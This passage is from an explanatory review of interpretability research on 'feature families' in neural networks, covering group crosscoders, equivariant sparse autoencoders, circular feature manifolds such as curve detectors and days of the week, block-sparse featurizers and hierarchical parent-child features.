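An earlier method, which the paper describes without giving results, would have been a fairer baseline. This method measures an ordinary feature's activation on every transformed version of many images, then looks for the reordering of those activations that best matches another feature's. Gorton preferred the crosscoder partly because the earlier method produces extremely long lists.

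The dictionary vectors also show the symmetry of each feature, which one finds by comparing the blocks within a single vector rather than comparing two features. The table gives the ideal results for four rotations, where l and m are perpendicular directions for horizontal and vertical lines and o is the direction for a circle.

| Feature | Blocks at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° | Similarity of blocks 90° apart | Similarity of blocks 180° apart |
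|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | a, b, c, d | 0 | 0 |
| Line | l, m, l, m | 0 | 1 |
| Circle | o, o, o, o | 1 | 1 |

Gorton shows the full 32 × 32 grids of similarities for three features with different amounts of curvature. The curve detector's blocks match again only after a complete turn, while a line detector's blocks also match after 180 degrees, which produces extra diagonal stripes in the grid.

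These patterns agree with the stabilisers that group theory predicts. They also show how close a feature is to being symmetric, which a yes-or-no stabiliser cannot do. For example, a line detector with a slight preference for one end would still have a high but imperfect similarity at 180 degrees.

### How much the group crosscoder establishes

The block patterns are fairly convincing because a curve and a line should differ in exactly this way and the method used no labels to distinguish them. But the paper includes only three of these grids. A count of how many features had each kind of symmetry would show whether the examples are typical.

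The evidence for the clusters is weaker. It comes from one layer of one network, a favourable choice because researchers had already described that layer's families in detail. Anyone who labels the clusters with the old taxonomy in mind may overlook features that don't fit. Gorton gives no numerical measure of agreement between the clusters and the 2020 groups. The adjusted Rand index, which Bashiri's team used for neurons, could provide one, but someone would first have to match directions to units, since the taxonomy contains only units. UMAP can also exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so a clear gap on the map doesn't establish a clear boundary in the original similarities.

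Taking the highest of 32 similarities also inflates S_ij by chance. The highest of 32 independent random values is typically about two standard deviations above their average. This effect would be negligible for random vectors with 15,360 independent entries, because the standard deviation of their cosine is only 0.008. But units in a layer are correlated, and so are the layer's responses to slightly different rotations. If the dictionary vectors effectively varied in only 50 independent ways, the standard deviation would be 0.14, and the highest similarity between unrelated features would typically be about 0.29.

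The increase would also differ between pairs. All the blocks of a circle detector are alike, so every reordering gives the same score. Two features without any symmetry can have up to 32 different scores, from which the maximum is taken. This might group unrelated oriented features together and leave circles separate, which would look like a meaningful division. Shuffling the blocks of each vector at random and recalculating the scores would test for this.

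The method would also need changes to handle other families. Gorton suggests adding scale or hue. Hue would fit easily, but the blocks for different scales would have no natural cycle, and replacing a dog with a person would require a way to transform every training image. The crosscoder therefore has most of the limits of the orbit definition, though it handles missing and inexact members much better.

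Apparently nobody has repeated the full analysis on another layer or image classifier. Jerpelea and Ananthram extended crosscoders to compare features between two models, not to study rotations.

### One matrix for every rotation

A group crosscoder learns a separate block for every transformation of every feature, so its dictionary grows with the size of the group. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a more compact method that assumes one rule for all features. If a(I) is a layer's response to an image and g is a 90-degree rotation, they look for a matrix M such that

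a(gᵖI) ≈ Mᵖ a(I)

for every image and every number of quarter-turns p. If this holds, and d is the direction for a curve facing up, then Md, M²d and M³d are the directions for the other three orientations. The family is the orbit of d under M. A direction for a circle should stay the same when multiplied by M, and a direction for a line should return after two steps.

They train the matrix separately from the autoencoder. The encoder learns to give all rotated versions of an image the same strengths. The decoder rebuilds the activations for one standard orientation, and Mᵖ turns them into those for the image's actual orientation. The dictionary can therefore contain one direction per family instead of one per orientation. For a group that includes reflections, they learn a second matrix.

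An earlier workshop paper, *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, had found that a single matrix could explain how activations change when simple synthetic images rotate. Erdogan and Lucic tested this on two small networks trained to reproduce images of shapes and on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In all three, the learned matrices explained more than 97% of the variance in the transformed activations.

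This is strong evidence for linear equivariance on these images but, as with the linear rules that Lenc and Vedaldi fitted, it isn't evidence that the units form families. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) cautions that image models without built-in rotation symmetry generally don't learn it from data. A matrix that works for quarter-turns of simple shapes may work less well for photographs turned by 22.5 degrees.

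The team also tested whether the autoencoder's features were useful for answering questions about an image. Each image had a shape in each quarter, and a small classifier used the autoencoder's reconstruction to answer 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contained a particular shape in a particular orientation. The table gives results for quarter-turns when the reconstruction used only the four most relevant features. The F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

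| Question | Ordinary autoencoder | Ordinary, four times as wide | Equivariant autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this shape present? | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Is it in this orientation and this position? | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The advantage is largest when orientation matters. Part of the reason may be that the formula needs the number of quarter-turns p, which the encoder discards by design. If the experimenters supply p, the equivariant version gets some information about orientation that an ordinary autoencoder has to store in its features. That explanation applies less to the first question, which doesn't depend on orientation, yet the equivariant version did better there too. Erdogan and Lucic also report benefits on images of galaxies and blood cells, but they note that classifiers often do better with the original activations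 than with any autoencoder.

They also compared the methods on artificial activations whose true features they knew. As the number of features grew, the equivariant autoencoders recovered the true directions better than the alternatives, which included their own version of the group crosscoder, despite reconstructing the activations less accurately. So a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the right members of a family. But the artificial features all transformed under a single matrix, which is the assumption built into the equivariant autoencoder, so they didn't test how well it works when that assumption fails.

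A researcher could check the two approaches against each other on mixed3b by fitting M to 22.5-degree rotations of photographs and multiplying it by the first block of a curve feature. If the same symmetry holds for all the layer's features, the result should be close to the second block, which the crosscoder learned without any rule linking the blocks. Large differences would identify the features that break the symmetry.

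## Is a family many features or one?

Erdogan and Lucic's dictionary needs only one direction per family. Some researchers go further and argue that the layer itself has only one feature per family. On this view, the network represents a curve's orientation as a position on a loop in activation space, and each curve detector covers one stretch of the loop. Such a loop is a feature manifold, a curved set of activations along which one property varies continuously. Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire regard the number of curve directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as an artifact of the method. If they are right, the curve family has no definite number of members.

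### The same circle with 8 detectors and with 16

Suppose a layer represents a curve at angle θ by two activations, (cos θ, sin θ). As the curve turns, these trace a circle, which has no natural division into 8 or 16 parts. A researcher then trains two sparse autoencoders on the layer, one with 8 directions and the other with 16. If the directions spread out evenly, they are 45 degrees apart in the first autoencoder and 22.5 degrees apart in the second. Each direction responds most strongly to curves at its own angle, so the researcher would find a family of 8 curve detectors in one autoencoder and 16 in the other, although the network is the same.

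The larger autoencoder has a reason to use all 16, since the sparsity penalty grows with total strength. Suppose neighbouring directions are δ apart and a curve lies φ past one of them. Rebuilding the curve exactly from the two neighbours takes strengths of sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and sin φ/sin δ, which add up to

cos(δ/2 − φ) / cos(δ/2).

This total is 1 when the curve lies on a direction and larger when it lies between directions. The table gives the average total over all angles. The last column gives the share of the variance an autoencoder would miss if it could use only one direction per curve.

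| Directions | Spacing | Average total strength | Variance missed with one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 | 5% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.01 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 11.25° | 1.003 | 0.3% |

Extra directions always help, but by less and less. An autoencoder should keep dividing the circle until its remaining directions are more useful elsewhere.

*Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a blog post about a project with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann, reports an experiment that supports this. The team made artificial data by adding together random points from 1,600 circles in a 200-dimensional space, with about 16 circles contributing to each sum. They trained one ordinary autoencoder with 12,800 directions, or 8 per circle, and another with 25,600, or 16 per circle. The larger one learned about twice as many directions per circle, although three directions, 120 degrees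 apart, are enough to reach every point of a circle without negative strengths. Both autoencoders modeled the data poorly, recovering only about half the variance, but dictionary size seems to be the only plausible cause of the doubling.

### When several numbers form one feature

Without a definition, one could call any two unrelated features a single two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a way to rule this out. They define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a list of d numbers to some of the inputs, and they call the feature active on those inputs. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its axes so that the list splits into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

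- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The team's example is the latitude and longitude of places. They call such a feature separable.
- The parts are never active together, as when a model uses a separate number for each breed of dog. They call such a feature a mixture.

A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible. The circle (cos θ, sin θ) is an example. However one rotates the axes, knowing the first coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the second, so the two are not independent. Both are also nonzero for almost every curve.

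Real activations never fit these conditions exactly, so the team replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other. The mixture index is

M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ),

where f is the list of numbers, v is a direction, c is a constant and ε is a small number such as 0.1. It finds the direction along which the feature, while active, is most often close to some fixed value. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. With ε = 0.1, a perfect circle has a mixture index of about 0.22. Two equally common features that never occur together score at least 0.5.

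For curve detectors, the result depends on what we take the feature to be. Suppose there are eight evenly spaced detectors, each of which responds to curves within 45 degrees of its preferred orientation. Each detector is inactive for 270 of the 360 degrees, so the list of eight activations has a mixture index of at least 0.75 and looks like eight separate features. But if we project the same activations onto the plane in which they vary most, they trace a nearly perfect circle, with an index of about 0.22. Engels and colleagues calculated their scores on two-dimensional projections, in which eight separate detectors and one circular feature look the same.

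To find candidates, the team took the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and linked every pair whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. Neighbours on a circle of 8 evenly spaced directions have a similarity of 0.71, rising to 0.92 for 16 directions, so a chain of neighbours can connect opposite members. In GPT-2, a small language model, this kind of clustering found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 clusters ordered by the two scores. The team had already picked them out by eye, so the ranking is mainly a check that the scores are informative. They found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether that is because few exist.

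They also tested whether language models use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B correctly completed only 31 and 29 of 49 sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". The team replaced the activation in the circle's plane with the point for a different day, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation, so the plane carries most of the information about the day that the model uses.

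### A ring or seven points

A feature can be multidimensional without being continuous. When Engels and colleagues wrote "very early on Monday" or "very late on Monday", the activation moved slightly towards Sunday or Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the circle does not represent time continuously.

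They first moved the activation around the ring at constant speed in an early layer and measured the effect on later layers. The later layers changed little while the activation was near a day, but changed rapidly between one day and the next. The change was smoother when they did the same close to the output. Earlier experiments that found smooth changes had intervened at late layers, where there is little computation left to turn a gradual change into a step.

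Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The team then moved the activation halfway to the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the hour the model predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of equal size in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between early and late times, moved the predicted hour by one to two hours.

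Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations between the days on the ring either. As sentences became more evenly balanced between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is better described as seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

They acknowledge that much of the step pattern comes from the names of the days as possible next words, and that continuous concepts such as colour remain untested. Curves may well behave differently, since there are only seven days but a curve can have any orientation. Still, their result means that a circular arrangement alone is not evidence of continuity. The curve detectors could be separate features, discrete states within one multidimensional feature, or samples of a continuous one.

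### Dictionaries of blocks

If some features are curved, ordinary sparse autoencoders will represent them awkwardly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of directions reconstructs every point of the manifold to within a chosen error. In shattering, different directions cover different parts of the manifold with almost no overlap. In dilution, many partly redundant directions overlap, and no small group is enough.

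They first hid 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it used about four directions at a time, and did worse with fewer or more. They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a manifold took many more directions than the dimensions it occupied. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example in which a direction labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of a temperature manifold and another, for extreme heat, fires at the other end. Both labels are reasonable, but you can't tell from them that the two directions measure the same quantity.

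To put such directions back together, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if direction i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ),

where hᵢ accounts for how often direction i fires at all and Jᵢⱼ for any direct link between i and j. A strong link of either sign counts as evidence that two directions belong together. A curve detector and a dog snout detector seldom fire together simply because both are rare, and the h terms absorb this. Two opposite curve detectors exclude each other more than their rarity predicts, so J should be clearly negative.

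In a test on colours, days and temperatures, this method separated the three groups, whereas the cosine similarity of the directions did not. Engels and colleagues did cluster successfully by cosine similarity, but this test used only three directions per group, so most of the neighbours needed to form a chain were missing.

It would be simpler to learn the groups during training. The team behind *Negative Results on Group SAEs* tried this by placing the directions in pairs and changing the sparsity penalty to

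Σ √(zᵢ² + zⱼ²),

where the sum runs over the pairs and zᵢ and zⱼ are the strengths of the two directions in a pair. Using both directions of one pair at strength 1 costs 1.41, while using one direction from each of two pairs costs 2. This should encourage each pair to span the plane of one circle. At first, the pairs consisted of two copies of the same direction, because splitting a strength of 1 into two halves reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.71. The team added a term that made the directions in each pair perpendicular, but the autoencoder still learned several pairs for each circle. They never solved this problem.

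The cause may be that the strengths could not be negative. Without negative strengths, a pair of perpendicular directions can cover only a quarter of its plane, so covering a whole circle takes four pairs.

On GPT-2, the paired directions had related meanings, and many fired for several neighbouring months, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's directions fired mostly for one. But representing the planes for days and months still took many directions. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* also raises a more basic doubt about whether such groups are multidimensional features or only correlated one-dimensional features.

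Fel and colleagues developed block-sparse featurizers, which allow negative strengths. These rebuild a layer's activations as

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g,

where D_g is a block of b directions and z_g is a list of b strengths. In two of the three versions, the method keeps only the k blocks for which the length |z_g| is greatest. Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't affect this length, so no orientation within the block has a special status. The length |z_g| measures how strongly the feature is present, and the position of z_g within the block gives its current value, such as the angle of a curve.

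In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report a test on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes. The matching block reproduced between 93% and 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution. The same number of directions from an ordinary autoencoder reproduced about 53%, even when the best ones were chosen. The data followed the block model by design, so this is good evidence that the method works when its assumption is true, but not that the assumption is true of real networks.

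Part of the evidence from real networks is that grouping directions into blocks can shorten the description of a network's activations. Fel and colleagues calculated how many bits it takes to describe the activations of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, at a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because one index identifies several directions. For example, specifying which 8 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 64 bits, while specifying which 32 of 4,000 directions are active takes about 265, although both codes use 32 numbers if each block has four dimensions. The shortest descriptions came from blocks of two to four dimensions. When the team allowed 16 dimensions per block, the blocks effectively used about three on average, as measured by stable rank, which is roughly a block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest axis.

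So blocks describe this model's activations more briefly than single directions do, but later layers may still use the directions within a block separately.

### One block for all the curves

Fel and colleagues also trained a block-sparse featurizer on InceptionV1 and found that a single 16-dimensional block responded to drawn curves in every orientation. As a curve turned, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. The team split this loop into harmonics, which repeat once, twice, three times or more in a full turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in all. The first harmonic distinguishes orientations across the full 360 degrees, while the second is the same for curves that face opposite ways. The team takes this as evidence for a single continuous feature.

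However, entirely separate detectors would produce much the same harmonics. Suppose detector k has activation h(θ − θₖ), where h is a tuning curve that all the detectors share and θₖ is the detector's preferred orientation. If the detectors use perpendicular directions, the share of variance in each harmonic depends only on the shape of h. For a tuning curve that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 45 degrees on either side of its peak, the first three harmonics account for 42%, 30% and 17% of the variance, or 89% in all. The individual shares differ from those in InceptionV1, but a different tuning width or some overlap between the detectors would change them. A baseline of separate, regularly tuned detectors would be a fairer test than the random baseline the team used.

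The block also shows that stable rank can understate the number of dimensions needed. Three harmonics need six dimensions, two for each. But if the loop in each plane is round, the strongest axis accounts for about 30% of the variance, so the stable rank is only about 3.4.

### Separate parts and a continuous property

Even if orientation is continuous, the units that measure it can still be separate parts. The wavelength of light is continuous too, but most people have three kinds of cone cell, and that number is a real property of the eye. *Curve Circuits* documents that each curve unit in InceptionV1 has its own weights from the early curve detectors. The network also applies ReLU to each unit separately, so rotating the axes of the ten units before ReLU would change the network's output. A researcher can also delete one unit and leave the other nine intact. The number of units and the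 gaps between the orientations they detect are therefore facts about the network.

This reply works for units but not for the directions in an autoencoder's dictionary, which have no weights of their own in the network. Both sides can be partly right, because an autoencoder may divide a circle arbitrarily even when the network divides it into ten definite parts.

Defenders of the single-feature view could answer that a later unit sums its inputs from all the curve detectors. If the unit's weights vary smoothly with the detectors' preferred orientations, the sum may depend on only a few harmonics, and using 20 detectors instead of 10 would make little difference to the unit.

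Nobody seems to have tested whether the layers after the curve detectors work this way. The test should use a pattern for which the two views predict different results. Moving the activation smoothly from one detector to the next would not be enough, because overlapping detectors also produce a gradual change. Instead, one could show the network a photograph with a curve at 45 degrees and replace the curve detectors' activations with the sum of their activations for curves at 0 and 90 degrees. In the plane of the circle, (1, 0) + (0, 1) points towards 45 degrees. If later layers respond only to an angle in this plane, they should treat the sum, once scaled to the right strength, as one curve at 45 degrees. If they respond to the detectors separately, they should treat it as two curves in the same place. As a control, one could make changes of equal size in random directions, as Gupta and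 colleagues did. The intervention would have to be early enough to leave several layers of computation after it.

But anyone who treats the family as a single feature must choose its number of dimensions before such a test. The sum and the single curve differ in their second harmonic, so a block that includes it can distinguish them. With enough harmonics, the block contains all the information in the ten activations and differs from them only in its choice of axes. If Fel and colleagues are right that three harmonics describe most of the feature, later layers should hardly respond to changes in the ten activations that leave those harmonics unchanged, even when the changes are as large as those that real photographs produce. If later layers do respond, the detectors carry distinctions that the proposed feature leaves out.

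### Families with a parent

"Feature family" has also come to mean a general feature with more specific ones beneath it. This meaning grew out of work on feature splitting. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several directions often replace one from the smaller dictionary, each covering part of its subject. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this in dictionaries of 3,072 to 9,216 directions. They trained the dictionaries on embeddings of about 425,000 astrophysics and computer science abstracts, where an embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes a text. Some directions reappeared almost unchanged in the larger dictionaries, while others covered narrower topics.

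Going from 8 curve directions to 16 is also splitting, since each stretch of the circle becomes two narrower ones. But splitting relates features in two dictionaries, while O'Neill and colleagues use "feature family" for a group of features within a single dictionary. A family has a parent feature that is active often and several child features that are active less often, usually on texts that also activate the parent.

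Their algorithm counts the texts on which directions i and j are both active (Cᵢⱼ) and divides by the number on which i is active (fᵢ). Suppose a direction for galaxies is active on 1,000 abstracts and one for dwarf galaxies is active on 100, of which 90 also activate the galaxy direction. Dividing 90 by the dwarf galaxy count gives 0.9, and dividing it by the galaxy count gives 0.09. The algorithm discards values below 0.1. It then builds a maximum spanning tree, which connects the directions through their strongest links without forming loops, and points each link from the more frequently active direction to the less frequent one. Each direction with no link pointing to it starts a family, which includes everything below it. To find smaller families inside larger ones, the team removed the parents and repeated the process, for three rounds in total.

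The families typically had five to seven members. In the two smaller astrophysics dictionaries, children occurred with their parent about 11 or 12 times as often as with one another. In the largest computer science dictionary, the ratio was only 1.2, so its hierarchy is much less clear.

The algorithm also imposes some of the hierarchy that it finds, because a tree has no loops and every link must point one way. Suppose we apply it to the eight curve detectors. Neighbours share half of the orientations they respond to, so their links have a value of about 0.5 and pass the threshold. These links form a ring, so the tree has to leave out at least one of them. The remaining links point from detectors of more common orientations to detectors of rarer ones. If photographs contain slightly more curves that bulge upwards, the detector for those curves becomes a parent, though it is no more general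 than the others.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define hierarchy more strictly, using sets. A concept C is a set of examples, and Nᵢ is the set of inputs that activate direction i. A group of directions picks out the intersection of their sets, which contains the inputs that activate all of them. The group detects C if this intersection contains practically all of C, and separates C if the intersection equals C on the data. Approximation is stricter still, because it compares the two sets across the whole activation space, including regions that no known input reaches.

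To define parents and children, the paper takes every direction that is active on every input in a concept C, then finds the set E of all inputs that activate them all. If E contains another whole concept, C is a parent. If E contains no other concept but C lies inside the corresponding set for another concept, C is a child.

This is exact, but it describes the dictionary, not necessarily the subject matter. Zhang and colleagues tested it on artificial clusters of points, none of which was a subtype of another, and a hierarchy still appeared. The sets for central clusters covered 92–95% of the neighbours further out, while the sets for outer clusters covered only 70–73% of the neighbours further in. They warn that apparent families can reflect the shape of the regions where directions are active. A ReLU direction is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so if that side includes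 a central cluster, it tends to include the clusters beyond it too.

They also tested 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a language model, on tokens (words or parts of words) grouped by their first letters. Every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s". For each group, they considered the directions that fired on at least 70% of its tokens and chose the one that was active least often. In 58,104 pairs, one group contained the other, but the regions where their directions fired were strictly nested in the same way in only 0.8% of those pairs. In one dictionary, the direction for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with that letter, and 306 of these activated a direction for "st" instead. This is feature absorption, in which a specific direction fires in place of the general one. A family that is hierarchical in human terms can therefore fail both the set-based definition and a co-occurrence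 test.

Of the pairs that the dictionary did nest and whose more general direction was active on under 1% of tokens, about 70% were real cases of a general term and a specific one, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. The days of the week had their own directions, but these mostly lay outside the region for "time".

A small example shows how the two senses of "family" differ. Suppose a layer has one detector for any dog's head, one for a dog's head facing left, one for a dog's head facing right, and one for a poodle's head facing either way. The table gives their activations on four photographs.

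| Detector | Poodle, left | Poodle, right | Terrier, left | Terrier, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any dog's head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poodle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The left and right detectors are a family in the original sense, because mirroring a photograph moves activation from one to the other. Neither is more general, and they would still be a family if the layer had no detector for dogs in general. The dog and poodle detectors are a family only in the hierarchical sense, because every photograph that activates the poodle detector also activates the dog detector. Mirroring doesn't change either one's activation. Turning the poodle into a terrier doesn't move activation between them either, since the poodle detector drops to 0 while the dog detector stays at 1.
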